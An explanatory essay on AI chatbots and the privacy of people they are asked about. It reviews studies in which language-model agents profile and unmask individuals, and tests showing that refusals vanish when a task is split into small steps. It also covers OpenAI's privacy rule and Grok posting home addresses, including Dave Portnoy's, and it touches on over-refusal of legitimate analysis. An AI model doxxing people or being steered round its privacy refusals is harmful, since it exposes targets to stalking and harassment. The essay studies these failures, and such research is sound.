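# Should an AI's Privacy Protections Depend on Who the Person Is?

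## What does it mean for privacy to depend on who the person is?

Information privacy concerns who may learn what about whom. It became a practical problem for AI developers once people began asking chatbots questions such as how a senator voted, where an actor lives, who the woman in a viral video is, or whether the new neighbour has a criminal record. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can often produce an answer, so its developer has to decide when it should.

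An AI could protect everyone's privacy equally, or it could protect some people less because they are famous, have behaved badly, or are at the centre of a public dispute. Privacy law and journalism both make some distinctions of this kind, and people probably make more of them intuitively.

Here, the *target* is the person someone asks about, and the *requester* is the person asking. *Personal information* is any fact about an identifiable person, whether or not it is already online. *Locating information*, such as a home address or a daily route, lets someone physically reach the target. *Role-linked information*, such as a voting record or an office telephone number, bears on how the target performs a public role.

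### How an AI comes to reveal a fact

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classify privacy incidents partly by the model's role in them. Three of those roles matter for questions about other people: data store, search engine and inference engine.

Developers train language models on web text, and the models tend to retain facts that appear there thousands of times but usually not facts from a single obscure page. Mireshghallah and Li cite findings that text which appeared fewer than four times in the training data poses no significant privacy risk. Models are therefore more likely to recall facts about famous people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models, which almost always recognised public figures and got their gender right more than 99.9% of the time. This held even for the third of the figures with the fewest page views.

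Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied less prominent people in *Profiling for Pennies*. They recruited 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference and gave several models each person's name and employer. Without web access, the models either refused or produced a few supposed facts, almost none of them correct.

Web search changed that. Chen and colleagues built an agent (a model that carries out many steps by itself) to compile profiles of the same 30 people. Its two most accurate versions found about 70 and 96 facts per person, more than 90% of them correct, at a cost of under $3. Human experts found about 15 facts each, all correct. The researchers chose academics because they leave unusually long public trails, so these figures are near the most that such a tool could find about an average person in 2026.

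Inference is different because it can reveal a fact that isn't written anywhere. If a woman complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on her commute, a model can infer that she probably lives in Melbourne, even though she never said so. With enough clues like this, a model can work out who wrote an anonymous text.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, measured how often that works. (*Doxing* means publishing someone's identity, whereabouts or discrediting personal facts without consent, usually to expose them to others.) They used 1,250 anonymised transcripts, released by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI at work. Wen and Li gave each transcript to a model with web access and asked who was speaking. On the first pass the model returned a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 of those cases it had only found Anthropic's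 own dataset. Where an answer named an individual, Wen and Li ran up to four independent attempts and kept the match only if the same person came up at least three times, with high confidence at least twice. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

Wen and Li could not tell how many of the 43 matches are right. The release contains no list of names to check against, and a model that makes the same mistake four times passes their test as easily as one that is correct. Without a list, they also could not count the people the model had missed. They notified Anthropic and kept the names to themselves, partly because a wrong match would implicate a stranger.

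They then built a set of invented interviews for which they knew each person's identity. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and jobs. A model wrote an interview for each person based on the web pages that person had linked to, and reviewers removed the direct identifiers. Human judges who tried to tell the invented transcripts from Anthropic's real ones were right 49.3% of the time, which is about chance. The five strongest configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The rate for the general public is presumably lower, because everyone in the set had chosen to be findable.

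In practice, the routes overlap. With web search off, three models identified 15% to 28% of the 822 people, so the clues in those people's interviews were enough for the models to recall them from training data.

The results by occupation suggest that more famous people are not always more exposed. Averaged over all configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. Wen and Li's explanation is that a professor's university, subject and publications together identify one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with a large cast. The actors' interviews also contained fewer of the known details about them, which may account for some of the gap. Still, recall exposes people who are mentioned often on the web, while inference exposes people, often different ones, whose online records are distinctive and well indexed.

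Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone. On a sample of 143 interviews, average success at identifying people fell from 75% to 22%. But 58% of the answers that withheld a name still gave a substantial description of the person, with details such as occupation, institution and research area, which might be enough for someone who knew the field to identify them.

### Why gathering public facts can hurt

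A search engine can affect someone's privacy even when it reveals only what was already public. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar issue in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS reporter and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico. A state crime commission had identified his family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised-crime figures, and the company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The reporters argued that arrests and convictions are public events and that they wanted only what was on public record somewhere. The Court rejected their conclusion that Medico's privacy interest in the FBI's summary of those events was close to zero.

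The justices called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". They saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerised summary in one place. The summary removes the records' *practical obscurity*, which means that anyone may look at them but hardly anyone does because it takes so much effort.

The justices were interpreting the Freedom of Information Act, which covers government files, so their ruling does not bind a chatbot. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, has complained of the ruling's far-reaching effects on access to records. The reasoning still applies to AI, because a three-dollar profile removes the protection of anyone who was protected only by the effort of searching.

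Facts that are harmless separately can also do harm when combined. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest lets slip that the first person who ever confessed to him had admitted to a murder. Later, at a party, a man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. Each remark is harmless alone, but a guest who has heard both knows that the man is a murderer. Similarly, a runner's usual route and the hour at which she runs are each unremarkable, but a stranger who knows both can wait for her along the way.

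Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 participants, who rated a profile assembled from many sources as more invasive than single facts. But they disagreed about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". The survey is small, but the split is believable, because many people object to the finished profile and would struggle to say which step in assembling it was wrong.

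### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, has a theory that locates the wrong step. She calls it *contextual integrity*. On her account privacy has little to do with secrecy. Personal information moves around all the time, and should; privacy is intact as long as it moves by the legitimate norms of the setting it came from. To describe a movement of information, or *flow*, one has to fill in five blanks. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, do so for a visit to the doctor:

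| Parameter | What it covers | At the doctor's |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the person the information is about | the patient |
| Sender | whoever passes it on | the patient |
| Recipient | whoever receives it | the doctor |
| Type of information | what it is about | medical data |
| Condition of transfer ("transmission principle") | the terms on which it moves | for a check-up |

Suppose the doctor now sends the file to a specialist for a second opinion. Few patients would mind. If she sends it to the patient's employer instead, she betrays a confidence because of who receives it, even though the patient and the diagnosis are the same. If she sells it to the specialist, the recipient is acceptable but the sale breaks the norm. A theory that sorted facts into "public" and "private" could not distinguish these cases.

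Nissenbaum's examples show that privacy can depend on the *subject*, the person the information is about. Constituents expect to see how their representative voted, while citizens expect that no official can see how they voted. The information is a vote in both cases, but the person casts it in a different role. In her theory, subjects always appear in some role, such as patient, customer or elected politician. This leaves room for giving a senator less privacy about her work, but it doesn't obviously support giving someone less privacy because people dislike him. It is debatable whether celebrity counts as a role.

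Applying the theory to a chatbot is harder than applying it to a doctor. A typical request includes a name and a type of information, but the recipient and the condition of transfer are missing or can't be verified. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu insist that an analysis missing any of the theory's five parameters is inconclusive. By contrast, the Supreme Court in Medico's case treated the requester's identity and the purpose of the request as irrelevant under the Freedom of Information Act. Even if it agrees with Nissenbaum's theory, a developer that cannot check who is typing may end up closer to the Court's approach.

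Nissenbaum starts by presuming that settled norms are right. She then compares a new practice with them by looking at the interests of the people it affects, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She grants that critics may think settled norms came from whatever suited the powerful. Asking a machine about a stranger has hardly any settled norms yet, so contextual integrity is better at showing which considerations matter in a case than at deciding it.

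### Fame, conduct, controversy and sympathy

People arguing about whether someone "deserves" privacy tend to mix up four things. *Fame* is how many people know of the target. *Conduct* is what the target did. *Involvement in a controversy* means the target is involved in an event people are arguing about. *Sympathy*, unlike the other three, describes the observer, and is how much they like the target, approve of them or feel for them.

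Medico is a good test because few readers will have feelings about him. He was not famous, and the Supreme Court treated him as a private citizen. As for his conduct, the Justice Department had no record of any financial crime and refused to confirm or deny anything else. He was involved in a controversy because a state commission had named his family's company and reporters were looking into its contracts. People could agree on this description whether they liked or loathed him.

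The words used to describe a person affect how much sympathy readers feel for them. From the same facts, one writer describes a businessman whom the press is hounding over his family's company, and another describes a mob-linked contractor with a record to hide. A requester who typed the second version into a chatbot would be judging the man as well as asking about him. Choices about what to include also affect sympathy, though less obviously: how many years back to look, whether a relative's misdeeds belong in the account, and whether a quarrel is a public matter or gossip.

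Facts about a person are hardest to separate from dislike of that person when they concern conduct. "A court convicted him of fraud" reports a fact, while "He behaved badly enough to lose his privacy" is a judgment that dislike probably influences at times. The distinction is still usable. Kenneth Starr, a judge on the appeals court that heard Medico's case before the Supreme Court did, contrasted the criminal record of an "inconspicuously anonymous next-door neighbor" with that of a public figure or high official. He thought the public interest might outweigh privacy only for the public figure or official. One can disagree with where he drew the line, but applying it doesn't require knowing whether the neighbour is pleasant.

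### Six people, four requests

Six invented people cover most of the combinations that cause trouble.

| Person | Fame | Conduct | Controversy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator | known nationwide | no known wrongdoing | everyday political dispute |
| A film actor | known worldwide | no known wrongdoing | none |
| A person in a viral video | unknown until last week | shouted at a shop assistant | millions have watched the clip |
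| A man with an old fraud conviction | unknown | committed fraud twenty years ago and served his sentence | none today |
| A marcher at a hate rally | unknown | marched, lawfully, against an ethnic minority | the rally is in the news |
| A private neighbour | unknown | no known wrongdoing | none |

Sympathy has no column, because it has no single value. The senator's own voters and her opponent's would fill it in differently.

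Suppose someone asks a chatbot for four things about each of these people: a work record or office contact details, a home address, a health condition, and any past convictions. That makes twenty-four cases, and a rule for a model has to give an answer in each.

The request for the work record is role-linked and the easiest to defend, though it is less clear what "role-linked" means for people with no public role. The home address is locating information, which at least one chatbot, xAI's Grok, has given out on request. Such information rarely concerns the target alone, since the senator's address is also her family's. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of spillover, and seven of the eight open models it tested scored below 74% at identifying the other people whom a piece of information exposed. Even a very famous person may have told only a doctor about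 a health condition.

Suppose only one of the six people in the conviction request has a criminal record. If a model answers "none" for the other five and declines to answer about him, the refusal reveals that he has one. The Justice Department avoided this by refusing to confirm or deny whether it held any record of non-financial crimes by Medico, but that reply protects people with records only if the department gives the same reply about people without them.

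## What do AI developers tell their models, and what do the models do?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a short rule on other people's privacy. The rule has a narrow exception for public figures and doesn't mention wrongdoing or controversy.

### OpenAI's privacy rule

OpenAI starts by requiring its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive facts about a person, even if those facts can be found on the web. OpenAI therefore agrees with the Supreme Court in Medico's case that a fact can stay private after somebody has published it.

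OpenAI adds that whether information is private or sensitive depends partly on context, but it doesn't list which parts of the context matter. It says a model should be able to give information about public figures that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". In OpenAI's example, the model can give a public official's office phone number but should decline to give their personal number, because people expect a personal number to stay private.

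A sample conversation illustrates the same distinction. A user in Toronto asks for the mayor's telephone number and email address. OpenAI wants the model to give the contact details of the mayor's office and counts a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation of the *Model Spec*. The user then says they meant the mayor's personal mobile number, and the model should decline. It may offer to help the user reach her through official channels if they say why they want to, but it should not give out the mobile number, whatever the reason.

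The mayor's fame matters very little here. A user who wanted an obscure planning official's office number would presumably get it too. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the model should list some with their contact details, though none needs to be famous. In a third, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for the home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme. The model should withhold these, even if they have leaked online, and suggest a better way to approach the company. All three cases depend on whether the information is linked to the person's role.

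This makes the exception for public figures puzzling, because a fact that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm doesn't seem private or sensitive about anybody. Perhaps the exception adds nothing, and is only there to keep models from refusing ordinary questions about a senator's career. Or perhaps OpenAI means that fame changes what counts as private, so that a model could discuss an actor's divorce but not a neighbour's. The second reading seems more likely, since OpenAI would otherwise have little reason to single out public figures. But none of OpenAI's examples involves a fact like a divorce, so they don't show which reading is right.

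### What the rule leaves open

OpenAI doesn't define "public figure" in the rule or adopt any of the courts' definitions. The senator and the film actor are easy cases, but the woman in the viral video is harder because millions of people have watched her shout at a shop assistant and almost none of them had heard of her a week earlier. A model has to decide for itself whether she has become a public figure.

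"Generally public" is also ambiguous. It could describe facts that many people know or facts that anyone is allowed to look up. Suppose the senator has a twenty-year-old conviction for drunk driving, recorded only in a paper file at a county courthouse, which anyone may read but hardly anyone has. A model would keep quiet about the conviction if it took "generally public" to mean widely known, but might report it if it took the phrase to mean open to anyone.

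A bigger problem with the harm test is that true and important facts often harm politicians. A senator may lose the next election because of her voting record. Taken literally, the test would let a model withhold the information that voters most need. OpenAI presumably means harms such as stalking and fraud, but the rule doesn't limit the test to them.

OpenAI doesn't mention conduct or controversy, so the marcher at the hate rally should get the same protection as the private neighbour, unless the rally has made him a public figure. A requester's dislike of him shouldn't matter either. OpenAI gives its privacy rule the highest level of authority, called "root", so neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override it. Its rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals has less authority, and a user can override it with an explicit request. A requester who loathes the marcher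 may therefore be able to get the model to mock him, but not to reveal where he lives.

A good reason doesn't help the requester either. OpenAI classes sensitive personal data as "restricted content" and rejects any exception for informational or historical purposes or for a "good cause". This is in tension with its remark that privacy depends on context. The two are compatible if context helps a model decide whether a fact is sensitive, but the requester's purpose can't justify revealing a fact the model has judged sensitive. A reporter and a stalker who ask for the same home address then get the same answer. That is harsh on the reporter, but it is partly justified because a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, as OpenAI notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

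Requests are hardest to refuse when the target's conduct endangers the requester. A woman might ask where a violent former partner now lives so that she can avoid his street. OpenAI also has a root-level rule that models should try to prevent imminent harm, and when two root-level rules conflict, the model should by default do nothing. A model might avoid the conflict by directing her to the police or a support service. Still, the default favours the man's privacy, although no one has judged that he deserves it.

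OpenAI makes an exception for information that the user supplies. In its example, a user uploads a school's alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and telephone numbers, which the model should produce. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so reformatting it adds little risk, and the model should assume that the user has a right to it. The model may not add or infer missing entries. Without that limit, a user could upload a bare list of names and have the model complete it.

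The *Model Spec* text described here dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised it since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 revision dealt mainly with teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises in users' questions, and honesty about what a model can do. The notes don't mention the privacy rule for either revision, though they mention other small edits in both.

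OpenAI also distinguishes between people before a model talks to a user. It removes some personal information from its training data with a tool called Privacy Filter. According to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), the tool can tell "a famous scientist's biography" from "a private individual's contact details". These examples differ in both the person's fame and the type of information, so they don't show how the filter treats a famous scientist's home telephone number or a private individual's biography.

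All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI calls the *Model Spec* a target that is usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and says that the models people use don't yet fully match it. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach a model something that conflicts with it, and no training covers every situation that users create.

### Grok and home addresses

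xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers questions in public on the social network X. On 29 November 2025 Grok posted what appeared to be the home address of Dave Portnoy, the founder of the sports media company Barstool Sports. As Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, recounts, Portnoy had shared a photograph of his front lawn, which someone had vandalised as part of a football rivalry. The photograph showed an unusual mailbox but no address. Another user told Grok that they loved the mailbox and asked where it was. Grok replied that this was Portnoy's home and gave a full address in Florida. X's counter showed more than 1.3 million views of the reply, which was still up when Wilkins wrote about it for the technology site Futurism.

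The address Grok gave was probably right. Wilkins compared the photograph with Google's street-level images of the address and found what seemed to be the same yard, and a newspaper report about Portnoy's $28 million house confirmed the town. A wrong address would have sent Portnoy's enemies to a stranger's home.

Portnoy is famous and controversial, so the case tests people's intuitions as well as Grok's behavior. Wilkins notes that critics have attacked Portnoy for years over his remarks about race, women and sexual assault, and that some reporters who covered him or his company had their own personal details exposed. Wilkins thinks nobody deserves to have their address leaked, but finds "a certain degree of irony" in this leak. He also argues that Portnoy's taste for controversy should have made Grok more careful. That seems right, though readers who dislike Portnoy may be less inclined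 to notice it. A published address is more dangerous for someone with many enemies, so being controversial is a reason for more protection of locating information.

Later that week Futurism tested whether Grok would do the same to people who were not famous. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the reporters gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 non-public figures. The prompts were as simple as a person's name followed by the word "address".

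| What Grok returned | Number of names |
|---|---|
| A correct, current home address | 10 |
| A correct but outdated home address | 7 |
| A correct work address | 4 |
| Addresses and other details of somebody else | 12 |
| A flat refusal | 1 |

(The counts add up to 34, so at least one name probably falls into two categories.)

Grok often gave more than the reporters had asked for, including current telephone numbers, email addresses, and lists of relatives with their addresses. It named several of one person's children. When it did not identify a single person, it often listed several people with similar names and their supposed addresses, and asked for more details. In two cases it offered a choice of two such lists, apparently to find out which the user preferred.

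Dupré doesn't explain how the reporters picked the names, so we can't use the ten correct addresses to estimate how often Grok would succeed with a random American. The single refusal is more informative, because it shows that Grok almost never treated a stranger's home address as something to withhold. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined comparable requests and cited privacy, although Dupré gives no counts for them.

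xAI did have a rule of sorts. Its terms of service prohibited users from violating a person's privacy. Grok's model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its safeguards, mentioned filters that reject certain classes of harmful request. But according to Dupré, requests for personal information were not among the harmful requests that xAI listed there, whether the target was a public or a private figure. xAI had apparently forbidden its users to invade people's privacy without telling Grok to stop them. The company did not respond to Dupré's request for comment.

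The addresses were not secret. Companies called data brokers collect property records, court filings and similar documents, link them to named people, and sell the results, often for a few dollars. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, points out that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker listed as the source of at least some of the addresses. Grok was therefore acting as a search engine, and it made it easier to find addresses that are scattered across crowded and unreliable databases.

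These tests give no sign that either fame or obscurity protected people from Grok. But they can't show that Grok treated famous and obscure people equally, because Portnoy is only one case, and the user in that case asked about a photograph.

### Directions instead of an address

In January 2026, Sherman, a scholar at the American advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), ran a small test of other chatbots. He asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address", and all four refused.

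The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because Sherman didn't name anybody, so the chatbots were refusing a question they couldn't have answered anyway. He suggests that researchers test more models, including ones made outside the United States, and try to get around the refusals. The replies he got also don't show whether the chatbots would have treated a request about a famous person differently. GPT-5.2 refused to help locate "a private person's precise address", which could mean that it has a different policy for public figures, or could just be loose wording.

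Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find someone's home address. Gemini named four people-search websites and explained how to use county property maps, voter rolls and court records. ChatGPT described the same kinds of sources without naming any people-search websites, but it listed ten data brokers when he asked for the top ten. Both added warnings about stalking and harassment.

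It isn't clear that the chatbots did anything wrong here. People have legitimate reasons to look for an address, such as serving legal papers, and an ordinary search engine would turn up the same websites. Explaining how public records work also reveals nothing about any particular person. Sherman worries that clear instructions help a violent person who wouldn't have known where to start. OpenAI's rule doesn't clearly cover such a case. In its Acme example, one forbidden reply describes how the model itself will collect employees' addresses from a property map, not how the user could do so.

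When a model refuses to give out someone's information but explains where to find it, the refusal protects some people much better than others. ChatGPT mentioned that some people, such as judges and police officers, have legal protection from data brokers or have opted out. Finding someone with neither protection takes only a few more clicks than it did with Grok.

### The same people, with different tools

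Chen and colleagues' study of 30 computer scientists provides the clearest evidence about what triggers a refusal. The targets stayed the same while the tools changed, so any large difference in refusals must come from something other than who the person was. A dash means the researchers reported no result for that combination.

| Model | No web search | Web search | Search and extended reasoning | Deep-research mode | The researchers' own agent |
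|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its deep-research mode, in which a model searches for a long time and writes a report. But it refused for only one of the 30 people when the researchers ran it inside their own agent.

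Three of the four models also refused more often without web access than with it. Qwen3 Coder refused 29 of the 30 requests when it couldn't search the web and could hardly have revealed anything true, but refused none when it could search. Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lack a safeguard for this kind of request once they can search. Perhaps a model without search treats a question about an unknown person as a request for private data, while a model with search treats it as an ordinary lookup, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

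A model could reasonably regard an academic's career as public, so the researchers also recruited 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations and ran their agent on them with GPT-4.1. It refused none of these requests and found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed that 92% of these were correct. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, the agent worked out a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home, and a rough level of wealth. No single post contained any of this, and the volunteer was shocked.

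Chen and colleagues then added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks, which had almost no effect. GPT-4o failed to complete 7% of the requests at one stage of the process, and the rate was zero for every other combination of model and stage. The agent divides its work into small steps, such as rating how relevant a search result is or adding a fact to a list. A model given one step at a time may have no way to detect that it is helping to profile somebody.

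### Asking a model to unmask someone

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked at refusals in a different task, where the model has to identify the person behind an anonymous record. They gave models pairs of small invented tables, one with identified people and one with anonymous people, with exactly one person appearing in both. In one pair, the first table held customers' purchases and the second held anonymous product reviews.

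The researchers made three kinds of request about the same tables. In the first, they asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In the second, they asked the model to find anyone who appeared in both tables. In the third, they gave it a particular customer and asked it to find that customer's anonymous record.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
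|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find this customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The figures show how often each model identified the right person. In the first row, nobody had asked the models to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 usually identified the right person anyway while answering the business question. GPT-5 mostly answered the question without identifying anyone.

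None of the models refused the business question, and they rarely refused the two explicit requests. Refusal rates ranged from zero to 25%, depending on the model and the kind of clue. GPT-5 had the highest rate, refusing five times in 20 attempts when asked to find a particular customer using times and places. Ko and colleagues suspect that this request looks like surveillance, whereas matching someone by their shopping habits looks like routine analysis. If so, GPT-5 sometimes applies something like the distinction between locating information and other personal information.

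The targets were invented, so fame played no part, but their suspected conduct may have. In Ko and colleagues' example, the person making the third request says they suspect the customer of posting anonymous reviews to boost a product's ratings. The second request mentions fraud detection, and the business question contains no accusation. A model might be more willing to unmask a suspected cheat than an innocent shopper, but the experiment can't show whether it is, because the accusation and the explicit request appear together.

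Invented tables are also easier to work with than real data, which may not contain a match, so Ko and colleagues tested real data too. In 2006, the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without their names. The researchers chose 40 histories that were rich in clues and gave them to a Gemini agent with web access. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Attaching a name to a search history also exposes that person's searches about illness, debt and family crises.

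An instruction to protect privacy worked far better for Ko and colleagues than for Chen and colleagues. When Ko and colleagues told the models not to link the two tables and to refuse requests to identify individuals, success at finding a particular customer fell to 2% for GPT-5, 3% for Claude 4.5 and 20% for o4-mini. Their instruction described the model's exact situation, with one identified dataset and one anonymous one. The model could also see the whole task, whereas Chen and colleagues' agent hid it from the model.

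The instruction also made Claude 4.5 much less useful. On the tasks that named a customer, its score for completing the legitimate part of the work fell from 0.99 to 0.45, because it began refusing analysis that identified nobody. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. In its Toronto example, OpenAI counts withholding the mayor's office number as a violation. By that standard, many of Claude's extra refusals would count as failures too.

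These refusal rates no longer apply to many users, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. It did not withdraw them from the service it sells to software developers, which someone building a profiling agent would use.

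## Does fame reduce what a person may keep private?

Courts were deciding how much privacy famous people keep long before chatbots existed. American and European judges agree that fame removes privacy protection from some facts about a person but not all, and they disagree about which facts.

### The American rule

In most American states, people can sue someone who publicises true facts about their private lives. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that summarises case law, set out the usual version of the rule in *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977). A publisher is liable only if the publicity would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person" and the fact is "not of legitimate concern to the public".

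In the institute's examples, a newspaper may report that "Mrs. B did her washing yesterday", because no reasonable person would feel seriously aggrieved, but it may not print without her consent a photograph of a woman nursing her child. Even a very offensive disclosure is lawful, however, if the public has a legitimate interest in it.

The tort does not cover facts in public records. The institute lists dates of birth, marriages, military records and court filings as examples, and reasons that repeating a public fact does not expose anything private. The tort can still cover tax returns, because the public can't inspect them. The U.S. Constitution also limits the tort. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a broadcaster had named a rape victim whose name was in the indictment. The Supreme Court held that states may not punish truthful reports of information in open court records.

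This seems to conflict with the Court's later view, in Medico's case, that scattered records keep some privacy through practical obscurity. But in *Cox* the Court protected a publisher who already had the record, while in Medico's case it decided whether the government had to hand over a summary. For example, a reporter who finds the paper file on the senator's old drunk-driving conviction in the county courthouse may print what it contains.

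The exception for public records leaves home addresses badly protected, since many appear in property registers. A developer that copied the tort into its rules might produce a chatbot that behaves much like Grok. The institute did treat location as special in at least one situation, when someone has returned to ordinary life years after a newsworthy event. It says that revealing the person's present location and identity then "raises a quite different problem" from republishing the old record.

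Fame matters to the second condition, legitimate public concern. The institute uses the term "voluntary public figures" for people who sought a public role or public attention, as opposed to people whom events made newsworthy. Voluntary public figures have no right of privacy in their public appearances and activities. An actor can't sue for invasion of privacy over a review of his film, nor can a senator over a report of her speech, even if it is unkind.

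The American Law Institute considers public figures' private lives open to publicity only "to some reasonable degree". It thinks the public may have a legitimate interest in a film actress's home life and daily habits, but that she may keep some things private, such as her sexual relations. Publishers go too far when they stop informing the public and begin "a morbid and sensational prying into private lives for its own sake". The private facts they reveal must also be in reasonable proportion to whatever made the person a public figure, so a newspaper may reveal things about a president that it could not reveal about someone hurt in a car accident.

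"Reasonable" is a vague standard. The institute refers readers to the customs of the community, but it also admits that publishers have largely decided for themselves what counts as news. If newspapers print more gossip, people may come to regard more gossip as normal. The actress example is also harder to defend now. Her daily habits might include a run along the same path every morning, which would be useful to a stalker. The institute does consider harm to the person, so a court might well treat her running route differently from her taste in furniture.

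### Hulk Hogan's tape

*Bollea v. Gawker* tested the institute's example of a limit. Amy Gajda, a law professor and former journalist, recounts the case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In October 2012 the gossip website Gawker published about two minutes of video of the professional wrestler Hulk Hogan, whose real name was Terry Bollea, having sex in someone else's house. Hogan seemed not to know that a camera was recording, and he had not agreed to publication. He sued for invasion of privacy.

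Gawker argued that the tape was newsworthy and that the First Amendment gave it a right to publish true things about public figures. Two courts were sympathetic at first. In 2012 a federal judge refused to order Gawker to remove the video, noting that Hogan had appeared on reality television, published a book about his life and discussed his sex life in public. In 2014 a Florida appeals court overturned another judge's order against Gawker, finding that the affair and the video were both related to a matter of public concern.

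Both rulings were about whether a court could block publication before a trial. Gajda points out that neither dealt with how explicit the video was, and that the judges may not have watched it. At the trial in 2016, the reporter who wrote the post admitted that the graphic nudity had no news value. The jury awarded Hogan $140 million, which drove Gawker into bankruptcy. The two sides later settled for $31 million.

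The admission suggests a way to reconcile the early rulings with the verdict. Gawker may have been free to report the affair of a celebrity who talked about his sex life, but showing the sex added nothing the public needed. Fame can therefore make a topic newsworthy without making every detail so.

The verdict is weak evidence of what the law requires, because a jury doesn't set a precedent and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the award. Gajda argues that at least five Supreme Court justices would have sided with Hogan, based on their opinions in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a case about a secretly recorded telephone call. The evidence is good for two of them, who mentioned a recording of sex between two celebrities as an example of something truly private. The other three wrote only that public figures' telephone conversations deserve protection, so whether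 they would have sided with Hogan is more of a guess.

### What European judges ask

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that countries have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention protects both private life and freedom of expression. The court treats these two rights as equally important, so its judges can't start, as American judges tend to, by presuming that a true report is lawful.

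Princess Caroline of Monaco spent years trying to stop German magazines from printing pictures of her daily life, which showed her shopping, cycling, skiing and, in one series, tripping over at a private beach club. German courts had classed her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", which meant she had to accept being photographed in public unless she had withdrawn to a secluded place. Germany's highest civil court thought the public had a legitimate interest in knowing where she was staying and how she behaved in public.

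The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004). It held that the decisive question was whether the pictures contributed to "a debate of general interest". It found that they didn't, because Caroline held no official position and the pictures only satisfied readers' curiosity. The court added that, although she was famous, the public had no legitimate interest in knowing where she was, even when others could see her.

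This comes close to a ruling on information that can be used to locate a person, but it doesn't settle the senator's case. The judges relied partly on the fact that Caroline had no official function, and they said the weak protection German courts had given her might conceivably be appropriate for politicians carrying out official duties.

Judge Cabral Barreto agreed that Germany had violated Caroline's rights but thought his colleagues had given her fame too little weight. He considered her plainly a public figure and believed the public had some right to information about her life. He would have allowed the photographs of her shopping but not those of her riding or playing tennis, where she could expect to be left alone. His approach fits the intuition that a celebrity on a busy street has less reason to object to being photographed than one on a tennis court, but it would also let a photographer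 record every errand she ran.

German courts then changed their approach, and Caroline and her husband went back to Strasbourg over a photograph of them walking in St Moritz during a skiing holiday (*Von Hannover v Germany (No.2)*, 2012). One magazine had printed it beside an article about the illness of her father, Prince Rainier, then the ruler of Monaco, and which of his children were looking after him. The German courts had banned two other holiday pictures but allowed this one, because the ruler's health and his family's response to it were matters of general interest. The Strasbourg judges unanimously accepted that decision. They also now described Caroline as a public figure, whether or not she had official duties.

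The couple objected that the illness was a pretext, since the article barely covered it and a skiing picture had nothing to do with it. The European Court of Human Rights noted that Germany's Constitutional Court had already said a mere pretext would not justify printing a celebrity's picture. Even so, the connection between the picture and the illness looks weak, and anyone who wants to publish a private fact about a famous person can usually find a serious subject to mention alongside it.

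In *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* (2012), the publisher of the newspaper *Bild* complained to the European Court of Human Rights that German courts had penalised it for reporting a television actor's arrest. Police had found 0.23 grams of cocaine on the actor, whom the court called X, at the Munich beer festival. The court listed six considerations and applied each to his case.

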